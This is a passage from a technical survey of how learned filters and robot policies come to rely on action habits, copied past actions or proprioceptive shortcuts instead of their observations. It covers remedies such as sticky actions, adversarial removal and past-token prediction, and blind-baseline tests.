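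Blocking all evidence from the action discards a little useful information. If the odometry shows that the robot moved three metres in a straight line, it can't have been in a room two metres long. That inference depends on the building rather than the policy, so it would remain valid with a new driver. A filter can use it only if its motion model includes the positions of the walls, and this one had no map.

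### Training on more than one policy

Instead of building in the structure, one can vary the policy in the training data. Jonschkowski and colleagues trained the models on an equal mixture of runs from policies A and B, keeping the total at 1,000. All the models, including the LSTM, then did well on both policies. The LSTM therefore had enough capacity for the task, and its earlier failure was due to its training data.

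But the LSTM could have succeeded on both policies while still using habits. Suppose the training data mix the original driver of the earlier example with one whose habits are reversed. A single fast command is then equally likely in the hallway and the room, so it doesn't indicate where the robot is. But a recurrent network can use earlier steps to identify the driver. If clear images show that the robot was in a hallway during three fast commands, there is a 99% probability that the driver is the original one. When the images later become ambiguous, another fast command raises the probability of a hallway from 0.50 to 0.81, almost as much as if the training data had contained only that driver.

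Jonschkowski and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy is limited, because making the LSTM work with any new policy C would require training data that covers all possible policies without bias, which is difficult for any interesting problem. Mixing policies still helps the filter in a simpler way, because its observation model learns from every place either policy visits.

Random driving comes closer to removing the information that actions carry about the state. In *Particle Filter Networks with Application to Visual Localization*, Karkus, Hsu and Lee (2018) generated 45,000 training runs in 200 simulated buildings with a robot that moved forward with probability 0.8 and turned otherwise. They also drew the distances and angles at random, so the choice of action carried little or no information about the robot's location. Their network with a built-in particle filter still outperformed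 an LSTM, so the filter's structure probably has advantages besides resistance to policy habits. However, random driving is unsafe for many real machines, and it may rarely reach the places where a purposeful driver spends most of the time.

### Learned filters since 2025

Learned filters have recently become more accurate, but researchers have rarely repeated the test that the LSTM failed. In *DiffPF*, Wan and Zhao (2025) tested a filter in the same type of maze, using a diffusion model, a network that generates samples by gradually removing noise. Its typical final position errors in the three mazes were 12.3, 11.2 and 25.7 in the simulator's units, compared with 46.1, 103.2 and 182.2 for the best earlier method in their comparison. They did not change the policy between training and testing.

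Their filter also lacks the strict separation of the 2018 design, because a single network takes in both the observation and the predicted particles and generates the corrected particles. The action still enters only by moving the particles, so the network doesn't receive it as a direct input. But no fixed weighting step limits what the network does with the particles, so it could learn to favour the places where the training policy spent most of its time. The filter's accuracy under that same policy doesn't show whether the network has learned this bias.

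Solinas, Haluška and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Bayesian Filtering*, did test new policies. Their filter tracks one or more evaders moving through an arena with obstacles, using noisy distances from a single fixed sensor. It doesn't see the evaders' actions. Instead it averages over what their policy might do:

$$p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi) = \int \pi(a \mid s_{t-1})\, p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a)\, da$$

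The learned filter uses a network to compress the particles into a short description of the belief and generate new particles from it at the next step. Solinas and colleagues trained the network on evaders that followed four policies and tested it on four others. With one evader, an ordinary particle filter was more accurate on all four new policies. The learned filter was furthest behind on the wall-following policy. Solinas and colleagues explain that the training policies had rarely produced beliefs concentrated along walls, so the network had not learned to represent them. With five evaders, the learned filter beat the particle filter on every new policy, including the wall-following one.

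The test was easier than the maze test in one respect, because the researchers gave every filter the new policy and the exact equations of motion, while the LSTM in the maze was given no information that the driver had changed. Solinas and colleagues did not test an ordinary recurrent network. Their result does confirm the other weakness seen in the maze, since even a filter with the right structure does worse when a new policy leads to situations that were rare in training.

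### A recurrent network that seldom changes its memory

Another approach keeps a general-purpose recurrent network but discourages it from writing every input into its hidden state. Gumbsch, Butz and Martius (2021), in *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains*, call their version GateL0RD. Like a GRU, it blends the old hidden state with a candidate $\tilde{h}_t$:

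$$h_t = h_{t-1} + \Lambda_t \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}), \qquad \Lambda_t = \max(0, \tanh z_t)$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and the network computes $z_t$ from the current input and the old hidden state. In an ordinary GRU, the gate can get close to zero but never reaches it, so every input changes the hidden state slightly. GateL0RD's gate is exactly zero wherever $z_t$ is zero or negative, which leaves those entries of the hidden state unchanged.

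The training loss has a penalty for every open gate:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_t (\text{number of gates open at step } t)$$

The penalty $\lambda$ is the same whether a gate opens slightly or fully, so changing the memory is worthwhile only if it improves the predictions by more than $\lambda$. The current input also reaches the output by a separate path, so the network can use an action to predict the next movement without storing the action.

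In the main test, Robot Remote Control, an agent moved around a room. Once the agent reached a computer, its actions also moved a robot in another room. The observations gave both positions but did not show whether the agent controlled the robot. The networks received the first observation and 50 actions, and had to predict all later positions.

In the training data, the actions were random, but their size grew steadily from almost nothing at the first step to full strength at the last. The program that chose the actions set this pattern, which had no effect on how the agent or robot responded to them. A network could still use the size of an action to estimate the time step. It might learn, for example, that the agent usually reaches the computer late, because the early actions barely move it.

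Gumbsch and colleagues tested the networks on new sequences of the same kind and on sequences whose actions were random at full strength throughout. On the random-action sequences, the errors of the GRU and LSTM rose as training went on. The table gives the mean squared errors at the end of training, multiplied by 10,000.

| Network | Growing actions, as in training | Random actions | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
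| Plain recurrent network | 6.4 | 62 | 10-fold |
| GRU | 3.0 | 118 | 39-fold |
| LSTM | 1.8 | 173 | 96-fold |
| GateL0RD | 1.5 | 11 | 7-fold |

The ranking of the three ordinary networks reverses on random actions. An engineer who looked only at the first column would choose the LSTM over the plain network, even though the LSTM's error on random actions was nearly three times as large.

Further experiments support the explanation that the networks had learned the habit. When Gumbsch and colleagues trained the GRU and LSTM on random actions from the start, both were about as accurate as GateL0RD, so random actions were not too hard for them to learn. Choosing the learning rate that worked best on random actions reduced both networks' errors, but GateL0RD remained more accurate.

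The exact zeros also seem to matter. In two variants, Gumbsch and colleagues used an ordinary gate and penalized how far it opened instead of how often. Both variants beat GateL0RD on growing actions, but their errors increased drastically on random ones. GateL0RD opened a gate 98% of the time when the agent gained control of the robot and only 9% of the time at other steps, so its memory mostly recorded whether the agent had control, which the observations did not show.

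Patterns in the training data affected GateL0RD too. In a simulated robot-arm task, the gripper touched the object at the fifth step in every training sequence. When contact came one to five steps later, all the networks made much larger errors, though GateL0RD's rose the least.

These experiments test whether a network's memory picks up habits in how the actions were chosen. Because the networks received no true observations after the first, the results can't show whether a network would ignore an available sensor.

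### Teacher forcing and the billiard ball

A network can also come to depend on correct inputs if it always receives them in training. Under teacher forcing, as in the text autoencoders, a network receives the true previous value at each step, even if its own last prediction was wrong. When it later continues a sequence alone, it receives its own predictions instead, including their errors.

Gumbsch and colleagues tested this with a simulated billiard ball. The networks received only the ball's positions, with no actions, and were trained with teacher forcing to predict where it would go next. They were then given the first two positions and had to predict the next 50 from their own output. Only GateL0RD with its penalty made reasonable predictions. Gumbsch and colleagues think the other networks had learned to keep recalculating the ball's velocity from the true positions, while GateL0RD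 updated its velocity estimate mainly when the ball hit a cushion.

A calculation shows why this matters. Take a ball rolling in a straight line, and two networks that both make an error of 1 millimetre per step, always in the same direction. One works out the velocity from the last two positions it received, and the other keeps the correct velocity in memory. With true inputs, each is wrong by 1 millimetre at every step, so their training losses are equal. When they run on their own predictions, the errors after $n$ steps are

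$$e_n = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\ \text{mm} \quad \text{(recalculated velocity)}, \qquad e_n = n\ \text{mm} \quad \text{(remembered velocity)}$$

After 50 steps, the first network is off by about 1.3 metres and the second by 5 centimetres. The first network also turns each position error into a velocity error, and the velocity errors add up.

This is nearly the reverse of action-only tracking, because the network relies too much on its observations. A common remedy is scheduled sampling, which randomly replaces some true inputs with the network's own predictions, more often as training goes on. It improved all the networks on the billiard task, though GateL0RD still had the lowest average error. Gumbsch and colleagues also used scheduled sampling in Robot Remote Control, so it did not prevent the failures there.

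The sparse memory suits a ball whose velocity changes mainly at collisions, or an agent that gains control of a robot once. Gumbsch and colleagues warn that the penalty is "counterproductive" when the hidden state changes continuously. On a varied set of robot-arm movements, where the arm's hidden velocity kept changing, GateL0RD with the penalty did slightly worse than the ordinary networks, and without it did slightly better.

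That caveat applies to the corridor, where a robot whose wheels slip a little on every move needs a small correction after every reading, which a well-tuned Kalman filter provides. In GateL0RD, each correction would incur the full penalty for opening a gate. A strong penalty might therefore train the network to skip these corrections, and its estimate would drift.

### Habits that an agent teaches itself

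In reinforcement learning, the agent that learns from the data also chooses the actions. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) showed in *Bad Habits* that an agent's settled behaviour can make an important input seem redundant. They call this policy confounding.

The main example is a variant of the T-Maze. At the start, the agent sees a green or purple signal that shows which of two goals will give a reward of +1. The other goal gives −1, and every step gives a reward of −0.1. The agent always sees its own location but sees the signal only once, so at first it has to remember the colour. After it has learned the best routes, it always goes up after a green signal and down after a purple one. Its location then reveals what the signal was, so it can forget the colour without losing any reward.

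The formal definition concerns a representation $\Phi(s)$, which is the part of the state, or of the history if the agent can't see the whole state, that the agent retains. A policy $\pi$ confounds the representation if, for some states and actions,

$$R^\pi(\Phi(s_t), a_t) \ne R^\pi(do(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

or

$$P^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid \Phi(s_t), a_t) \ne P^\pi(\Phi(s_{t+1}) \mid do(\Phi(s_t)), a_t)$$

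$R^\pi$ is the reward and $P^\pi$ the probability under the policy. The $do$ operator, from causal inference, means that an experimenter sets the retained variables to these values. The calculation must then include every state with those values, even those the policy never visits. In the maze, an agent that follows its usual route to the green goal always receives +1. If an experimenter places it at that goal, the reward may be +1 or −1, depending on a signal that the location no longer indicates.

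A network can also infer the state from elapsed time. Suau and colleagues describe a grid with a fixed start where every move succeeds. Once the agent always takes the same route, the number of elapsed steps determines its location, so it can choose every action without observing where it is. The growing actions in Robot Remote Control could similarly indicate elapsed time.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in the ordinary maze and regularly tested them in a version with ice in the middle, which made them slide between the upper and lower paths. They compared PPO, which learns only from the actions of its current policy, with DQN, which also learns from older experience stored in a replay buffer.

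PPO's score on the icy maze rose at first and then fell as the agent settled on its preferred routes, although its score on the ordinary maze stayed high. DQN did well on both mazes when it stored 100,000 steps, because those steps included journeys from earlier, less settled policies. When it stored only 10,000, its score on the icy maze also fell.

To check whether the agents had forgotten the signal, Suau and colleagues changed its colour in a PPO agent's record of past observations and left everything else the same. After 10,000 training steps, the change strongly affected the agent's choice at the far end of the upper path. After 100,000 steps, it no longer affected that choice, but it affected the first move more than before. The agent had learned to use the signal once and then rely on its own location.

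More varied behaviour helped in this maze. When a random action replaced PPO's own choice 20% of the time, PPO kept its ability to handle the ice, and DQN with the small store recovered when it continued to explore with 10% random actions. The same noise did not solve the problem in another task, where an agent had to collect a key and then open a door at the other end of a corridor. The agent had learned to treat being near the door as proof that it had the key, and it failed when it started there without the key. Random steps probably rarely took it to the door without the key, so the training data contained little evidence against the habit.

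Suau and colleagues used feedforward networks that received a stack of recent observations, not recurrent networks. They describe their small grid worlds as teaching examples, but the definition covers any agent that acts on its history. A recurrent network might lose the colour more easily, because it has to preserve it in its hidden state through every update, while the stack supplied the original observation again at each step.

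## Policies that repeat actions instead of looking

A policy, which chooses actions rather than estimating a state, can similarly neglect its observations by repeating its own or its teacher's previous actions. This does more damage than in state estimation, because a wrong action also changes the situations the policy encounters next.

### Memorised moves in Atari games

In the extreme case, an agent can score well without reacting to anything it sees. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes one such agent, the Brute, which is a search algorithm and not a neural network. The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) lets AI agents play games made for the Atari 2600 console. The console had no source of random numbers, so in almost every game the same moves always led to the same result.

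The Brute builds a tree of every sequence of moves it has tried, with the screens and points that followed. Because the game is deterministic, the Brute needs to try a move only once at a given point in the tree to learn the move's effect there. It works backwards through the tree to find the best sequence so far and replays it, occasionally making a random move to look for something better. The screens add no information because the moves determine them. In an earlier evaluation under different rules, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. Like a blind baseline (a model without observations), it shows how well an agent can do without information from the screen.

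Machado and colleagues' remedy is called sticky actions. At each step, the game executes the agent's chosen action $a$ with probability $1-\varsigma$ and otherwise repeats the action it executed before:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. If a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. The table gives average scores after 50 million frames of training for the Brute and DQN, a neural network that learns from recent screens.

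| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

On Asterix, the Brute's score fell by 96% and DQN's by 11% when both were retrained from scratch with sticky actions. Because DQN was retrained, its small drop shows that it can learn to react to the screen, but not that the DQN trained on the deterministic game already did.

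Other researchers had tried randomizing only the start, for example by making the agent wait a random number of steps. The rest of the game stays deterministic, so methods like the Brute still do well. Replacing some actions with random ones can disrupt the agent too much. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, a single wrong move can be fatal. With sticky actions, an agent that detects danger can usually switch actions in time.

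Machado and colleagues proposed sticky actions as the standard for training and testing, and built them into a new version of the ALE. They also recommended ending an episode only when the game is over, and reporting the average score of the last 100 training episodes at several points up to 200 million frames. The ALE's current environments use a stickiness of 0.25 by default, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from the older deterministic games.

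### Why copying gives a low loss

Behavioural cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to predict an expert's actions. A driving policy often receives several recent camera images, because a single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving. Yet several groups have found that policies with more images predict the expert's actions better but drive worse. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, trace many of these failures to what they call the copycat problem, in which the policy learns to output the expert's previous action instead of working out the next one.

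They expect this when the expert's actions change slowly and the network can recover the previous action from its inputs. Two consecutive images can be enough, because the difference between them shows what the car was doing.

Suppose a recording contains 100 seconds of driving at ten frames per second. The expert's action is 1 for accelerating and 0 for braking, each half the time, and it changes ten times. Three possible rules have these losses:

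| Rule | Mean squared error on the recording | What happens on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Always output 0.5 | 0.25 | The car does not respond to anything |
| Repeat the previous action | 10 / 1,000 = 0.010 | A moving car never brakes |
| Respond to the images, with an error of 0.15 on every frame | 0.15² = 0.0225 | The car brakes at red lights |

Copying has a loss 96% lower than the first rule's, and also lower than that of the rule that responds to the road. Recording at 20 frames per second would make copying look even better, because the same ten changes would be spread over 2,000 frames, reducing its loss to 0.005.

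On the expert's recordings, a policy that copies the previous action is wrong for only a tenth of a second at each red light, because the next frame already shows the expert braking. When the policy itself is driving, the previous action is its own, so if it was accelerating, it keeps accelerating through the light. Testing on more of the expert's recordings would not reveal this failure.

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, give a general condition. Let $\epsilon$ be the fraction of frames on which copying fails, with an error of 1 each time, and let $\theta^*$ be the policy that would earn the most reward. Training prefers copying to this policy if

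$$\text{MSE}(\theta^*) > \epsilon$$

Noisy demonstrations and complicated images raise the left side, and slowly changing actions lower the right side. The argument is incomplete, as they acknowledge, because a third policy might drive well and also have a lower loss than copying. In the example, a policy that repeats its last action unless the images show a reason to change could get close to zero loss. But once the network has learned to copy, only 0.010 of the loss remains to train it to read the images, so it would learn slowly, like the corridor network that had already learned to add up its commands.

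### Evidence from simulated robots

To test for copying, Wen and colleagues used six simulated robots in 2020, hiding their speeds so that a single observation was not enough. They trained clones on the current and previous observation, then recorded each clone's actions as it controlled the robot. A small network learned to predict each action from the nine before it, and they measured its error on unseen runs. If a clone copies, its actions should be easier to predict than the expert's. Their action-predictability measure is

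$$\log \frac{\text{prediction error on the expert's actions}}{\text{prediction error on the clone's actions}}$$

The table gives this ratio before taking the logarithm, along with average rewards, for five of the robots.

| Robot | Expert's error ÷ clone's error | Expert's reward | Clone, latest observation only | Clone, two observations | Recurrent clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 8.0 | 1,780 | 275 | 293 | 315 |
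| Humanoid | 39 | 4,963 | 587 | 565 | 367 |
| Reacher | 4.6 | −10 | −79 | −64 | −75 |
| Walker2d | 5.4 | 2,428 | 363 | 592 | 190 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.3 | 1,336 | −38 | 820 | 830 |

The clone's actions were more predictable than the expert's on all six robots, and the clones with the highest ratios tended to earn the smallest share of the expert's reward. One Walker2d clone fell because its right knee stayed extended when it should have bent. Some HalfCheetah clones never started moving.

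The measure has weaknesses. A network trained on squared error outputs an average action, which is smoother than the expert's varied choices even if the network isn't repeating earlier actions. A robot that has fallen over may also move very predictably, so failure could cause predictability as well as result from it.

A recurrent network's memory did not solve the problem. The recurrent clones (last column) did about as well as the two-observation clones or clearly worse. On the sixth robot, Ant, the recurrent clone scored −311 and the two-observation clone 1,750. Wen and colleagues did not report how predictable the recurrent clones' actions were, so copying may not explain all of the difference.

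### Cars that stop and stay stopped

A driving policy that repeats its previous action can leave a car stuck. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. They trained policies on recordings of a rule-following program driving in CARLA, a realistic driving simulator. When the program's car was still, it almost always stayed still at the next moment. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again.

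Their policies received a single image and the car's current speed. The speed alone indicates what the car has just been doing, so a network can learn this rule without any memory. The misleading pattern here comes from the expert's recordings, whereas in policy confounding an agent's own habits make an input seem redundant.

More data may not help, because most driving consists of a few simple behaviours, and extra recordings can add ordinary frames faster than they add rare reactions. Codevilla and colleagues found that returns diminished beyond a certain amount of data, and that driving in unfamiliar surroundings even got worse.

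As a partial remedy, they trained the image layers to predict the car's speed as well as its controls. This encourages the network to use visual cues, such as traffic lights and free space ahead, to judge how fast the car should be going. Wen's group kept this extra task in their later CARLA studies, but their ordinary behaviour-cloned policies still repeated previous actions.

In *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that the squared change in the steering and acceleration commands was below 0.001 in 69% of steps in these recordings. They then selected moments when the car was moving and the policy kept it moving, and replaced all past images with copies of the current one, so that the car appeared to be stationary. An ordinary clone with access to past images switched to stopping in 41% of cases,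 although nothing in the current image required it.

A history that shows no motion is evidence about the car's speed, so some change in the command would be reasonable, but stopping altogether on a clear road is harder to justify.

### Remedies and what they cost

The main remedies remove information about the previous action, make copying it less rewarding, or make the current image easier for the network to use.

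**Adversarial removal.** In the 2020 study, Wen and colleagues split the policy into an encoder $E$, which turns the observations into features $e_t$, and a decoder $F$, which turns the features into an action. A third network, the adversary $D$, tries to recover the previous action from the features. The encoder learns to defeat it while still supporting a good prediction of the next action:

$$\min_{E,F}\,\max_D\; \mathbb{E}\left[L(F(e_t), a_t) - \alpha\, L(D(e_t, a_t), a_{t-1})\right]$$

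$L$ is a prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets the adversary's influence. The adversary also receives the correct next action $a_t$. Without $a_t$, the encoder would have to remove all information about $a_{t-1}$, including what it shares with $a_t$, which the decoder needs. The full method adds a penalty on the total information in the features.

This raised the reward from 293 to 1,086 on Hopper and from 592 to 1,296 on Walker2d. A version without the extra penalty predicted the expert's actions on Hopper about ten times worse than the ordinary clone but earned more than twice the reward. Wen and colleagues note that the method works poorly with images.

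**Weighting frames where the action changes.** The 2021 method by Wen and colleagues first trains a small network that receives only past actions. It then trains the policy with more weight on frames where this network predicts the expert's next action badly. In the worked example, the frames where the action changes would need a weight of only about 2.3 for the rule that responds to the road to have a lower loss than copying the previous action.

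The extra step takes less than 15 minutes and doesn't slow the finished policy. But if the changes are given too much weight, the policy learns ordinary driving badly and sometimes leaves its lane. The method could also emphasize mistakes in the recordings, because the small network can't predict those either.

In one version of the driving test, the weighted policy reached a lower unweighted loss than a policy trained directly on that loss, even on the training data. Ordinary training had therefore produced a policy that copied past actions even though another policy fit the recordings better.

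*Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) primes the main network with a rough prediction of the action, made by an added module that sees only the latest image. The main network receives this prediction together with the full history. The prediction contains no new information, but it gives the network an easy starting point that depends on the current scene.

The curves $1.5x^5 + 2x$ and $1.5x^4 + 2x$ illustrate the idea. They are close together between 0 and 1 and far apart between 1 and 2. A network trained on the first curve between 0 and 1 followed it well beyond that range if it also received $x^5$ as an input. When it received $x^4$ instead, it followed the second curve, although its training data came from the first. The example also shows that a badly chosen hint can steer the network to the wrong rule.

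Chuang and colleagues train a memory module on the full history to predict $r_t = a_t - a_{t-1}$, the difference between the next action and the last one. A separate policy module receives the current image and the memory module's features $m_t$. Training the policy module doesn't change the memory module, because changing it would let the policy go back to copying previous actions.

The aim is for the features to carry as much information as possible about the next action beyond what the previous action already provides. If the previous action is known, knowing the change is the same as knowing the next action, so

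$$I(m_t; a_t \mid a_{t-1}) = H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t, a_{t-1}) \ge H(r_t \mid a_{t-1}) - H(r_t \mid m_t)$$

The inequality holds because extra knowledge can't increase average uncertainty. Training can't affect the first term on the right, so making the change easier to predict from $m_t$ raises the lower bound.

With this method, the policy stopped in 16% of cases when its past images were frozen, down from 41%. Much of the improvement in driving seems to come from separating the two modules, though. The full method completed 52 of 100 routes and an ordinary clone completed 34, but a version whose memory module predicted the previous action, which it was supposed to avoid, still completed 47.

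The table compares the remedies on CARLA routes in dense traffic, using policies that receive no speed reading. Figures are per 100 routes, averaged over three trained policies. A timeout means the car neither crashed nor arrived in time, often because it did not start again after stopping.

| Method | Routes completed | Timeouts | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, no remedy | 34.1 | 36.1 | Copying |
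| Latest image only | 13.1 | 11.1 | No evidence of motion |
| Randomly hidden past images | 35.6 | 20.3 | Loses useful history too |
| Adversarial removal | 31.2 | 35.3 | Works poorly with images |
| Weighted changes | 41.9 | 24.8 | Weights need tuning |
| Priming | 49.3 | 12.0 | Designer must know which input matters most |
| Predicted change in action | 52.0 | – | Needs a second network |
| DAGGER | 42.7 | 23.0 | Expert must label 150,000 new steps |

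DAGGER is an older method that lets the policy drive, asks the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and trains on the answers. This directly addresses the mismatch between the recorded situations and those the policy meets when it drives, but it requires an expert to be available during training. Priming and predicting the change both did better than DAGGER here without an expert. The difference between those two is within the variation between training runs. Overlapping teams developed all four remedies and tested them on similar tasks, so independent comparisons would be valuable.

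### What a policy loses without its history

The simplest way to prevent copying from past images is to remove them. Whether this helps depends on what the current observation already contains. Wen and colleagues compared the same kinds of driving policy in 2021 with and without a speed reading:

| Input | Routes completed with speed | Routes completed without speed |
|---|---|---|
| Latest image only | 42.7% | 9.2% |
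| Latest and six earlier images | 33.0% | 25.7% |
| Same history, weighted changes | 43.4% | 36.8% |

When the policy received a speed reading, dropping the history worked as well as the remedy. Without the speed reading, success fell to 9%, because a single image could not show how fast the car was moving. Researchers who always supplied the speed might wrongly conclude that driving needs no memory.

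If a policy can't tell its speed from the current image, another sensor can easily supply it. Other information is available only from earlier observations, such as the presence of a pedestrian who has just disappeared behind a parked van. If a robot has to return a block to the side it came from, and the current image doesn't show which side that was, a policy without memory can succeed only about half the time.

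### Robot arms that rely on their own position

A policy can also use proprioception as a shortcut, relying on the readings of the robot's own body that lowered success in the robot-arm study described earlier. In *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025) removed these readings.

In one task, a robot picked up a pen and put it in a holder. All the demonstrations used a table 80 centimetres high and a holder in a fixed place. The gripper's position therefore almost determined what to do next, so the policy could succeed in training without looking for the holder. Zhao and colleagues adapted $\pi_0$, a vision-language-action model (a large pretrained network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements), and tested it at three table heights. The results table gives successes out of 30.

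| Information about the gripper's position | 80 cm, as in training | 72 cm | 90 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| True position | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Position shifted to cancel the change in height | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Height reading varied by up to 5 cm in training | 30 | 24 | 11 |
| None | 30 | 30 | 17 |
| None, with two wide-angle wrist cameras | 30 | 30 | 29 |

The second row shows that the robot could do the task at every height, and that it failed only because of the unfamiliar reading. Removing the readings and using wide-angle wrist cameras raised average success at new heights from 0% to 85% across three tasks of this kind. The effect was similar in two other kinds of policy. When Zhao and colleagues instead collected demonstrations at heights from 75 to 84 centimetres and kept the readings, success at new heights was only 12% on the pen task.

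Their remedy requires cameras that show everything the task needs and a policy that outputs movements relative to the gripper's current position. If the table and gripper both rise by ten centimetres, the wrist camera's image and the correct relative movement stay the same. When the policy output absolute positions or joint angles instead, success fell to zero in the new layouts, even without proprioception.

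A policy that uses only images can also be sensitive to the background and may need more training when the robot moves to a different room. When a task used only one of a robot's two arms, unusual images from the idle arm's camera sometimes made that arm move. These tasks required little memory of earlier events, so they don't show what happens when removing an input also removes memory the policy needs.

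### Diffusion policies that use past actions too little

A diffusion policy uses a diffusion model to generate a short sequence of movements that suits the observations. Like many recent robot policies, it doesn't output a single average action. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested whether diffusion policies also copy past actions.

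They used a similar action-predictability ratio, but predicted each action from only the one before it. A ratio above 1 means that the policy's actions are more predictable than the expert's. Older policies that output a single prediction had ratios above 1, as the copycat problem implies. Diffusion policies had ratios far below 1, typically between 0.01 and 0.1. Their actions were less predictable from the previous action than the expert's were, even though the policies received 16 steps of history.

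This ratio is evidence, though not proof, that some modern policies use past actions too little. A diffusion policy samples its movements from a distribution, which makes them less predictable. A robot arm that is failing at its task might also move erratically for reasons unrelated to memory.

The remedy, past-token prediction, is nearly the reverse of adversarial removal. The policy has to output its past actions along with its future ones, so it must retain information about the past actions. Torne and colleagues also first train the image encoder with a short history and then freeze it, which saves computation. At run time, the policy can generate several candidate sequences and choose the one whose reconstructed past best matches the actions the robot took.

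On four real-world tasks that required memory, such as counting two scoops or replacing an old mug with a new one, policies without history averaged 15% success. They often chose the wrong object or miscounted. Policies with history but without past-token prediction almost always failed on three of the four tasks, often because they grasped or placed things badly. Policies with both averaged 70% success.

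Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, dispute how fragile policies with long histories are. They trained nearly 200 policies, varying the design, amount of data and history length. The transformer design that Torne and colleagues used did badly in many of their tests, even with more favourable settings. A different design, which processes each past step separately and lets the action generator draw on all of them, did much better with long histories and needed less data than the usual version, which joins all the steps into one long vector.

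Two of their tasks help distinguish failures of memory from failures of control. The robot moves a block to the centre of a table, withdraws, and then returns the block to the side it came from. With long histories and little data, policies that had to push the block often failed to move it properly. Those that did finish usually chose the correct side, so their main weakness was control rather than memory. With more data, the policies both moved the block properly and remembered the correct side. When the robot could grasp the block instead of pushing it, half the usual amount of data was enough for reasonable results.

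Agarwal and colleagues suspect that overfitting leads the policy into unfamiliar situations once it controls the robot. They also question why past-token prediction helps, because all their ordinary policies already predicted past actions, yet some still failed with long histories. Freezing the encoder contributed to success in several tests, though not in the pushing task. Their implementation differed from the original, so the comparison doesn't show how much each part contributes.

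Their own remedy is to train one policy on many history lengths. Short histories give it fewer accidental patterns to learn, while long ones let it use memory when the task requires it. With limited data, this policy succeeded 1.25 to 2 times as often as the best ordinary long-history policy, depending on the task.

### Memory in vision-language-action models

Developers of larger robot models often compress the image history instead of supplying every image. Agarwal and colleagues describe several such systems from 2026. MEM, a memory system for vision-language-action models, summarizes distant events in language and uses a video encoder for recent ones, which requires extensive pretraining. BPP uses a vision-language model to select important moments from the history. RoboMME is a benchmark for comparing ways of adding memory to policies pretrained on many tasks with short histories.

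Compression could discourage copying, because a few widely spaced images reveal less about the last action than two consecutive ones. But it can also discard details needed for fine control. Agarwal and colleagues object that some of these systems assume the latest image is enough for precise movements, whereas several successful robot policies use a short run of recent images.

At least one memory task can be learned without compressing the history. In this task, a robot had to scoop marshmallows into a bowl exactly twice and then press a button, with an unknown number of marshmallows already in the bowl. The BPP paper had reported that lengthening the history failed on a similar task. Agarwal and colleagues, using a different robot, achieved a high success rate with 92 steps of uncompressed history and 100 demonstrations. They trained that policy from scratch for a single task, so it is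 still unclear whether a large pretrained model would use such a history equally well.

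## Tests that show whether a network uses its observations

To test whether a network uses its observations, a tester has to change something, such as an input, the noise, the hidden state or the driver. Low error on familiar data isn't enough, because it can also come from action-only tracking, policy habits or copied actions. The corridor examples here assume execution noise of 10 centimetres per move and sensor noise of one metre. With these values, the ideal filter's gain settles at 0.095.

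### Blind baselines

The tester trains a second network of the same design without the observations, called a blind baseline, and compares its error with the full network's. On 100-step corridor runs, the best possible blind network has a mean squared error of 0.505 square metres, and the ideal filter has 0.089. A full network with an error of 0.1 must therefore be getting information from its sensor. If its error were 0.5, it would be ignoring the sensor or using it badly.

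Thomason, Gordon and Bisk (2018), in *Shifting the Baseline*, ran this comparison on three navigation tasks in simulated homes. In Matterport Room-to-Room, the agent follows written directions; in THOR-Nav, it approaches a named kitchen object; and in EQA, it walks to the object a question is about. They replaced the images, the language or both with zeros and retrained each system. Every version still received its previous action and information about which actions were available. The table gives results in unfamiliar homes.

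| Other inputs | Matterport, success | THOR-Nav, success | EQA, final distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images and language | 19.6% | 18.1% | 4.17 m |
| Language only | 22.1% | 3.5% | 4.64 m |
| Images only | 16.6% | 7.5% | 4.11 m |
| Neither | 17.1% | 2.9% | 4.53 m |

In Matterport, the agent without images beat the full agent. Even the agent with neither input reached 17.1%, slightly above the 16.3% achieved by walking in a random direction under a hand-written rule. The training routes had regularities that this agent could memorise, such as rarely having a left turn immediately after a right turn.

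The training method affected the comparison. These agents were trained with teacher forcing, so they saw only correct routes. When Thomason and colleagues instead let the Matterport agents act on their own predictions during training, the full agent reached 21.8% in unfamiliar homes. The agent without images fell to 13.9% and the one without language to 13.3%.

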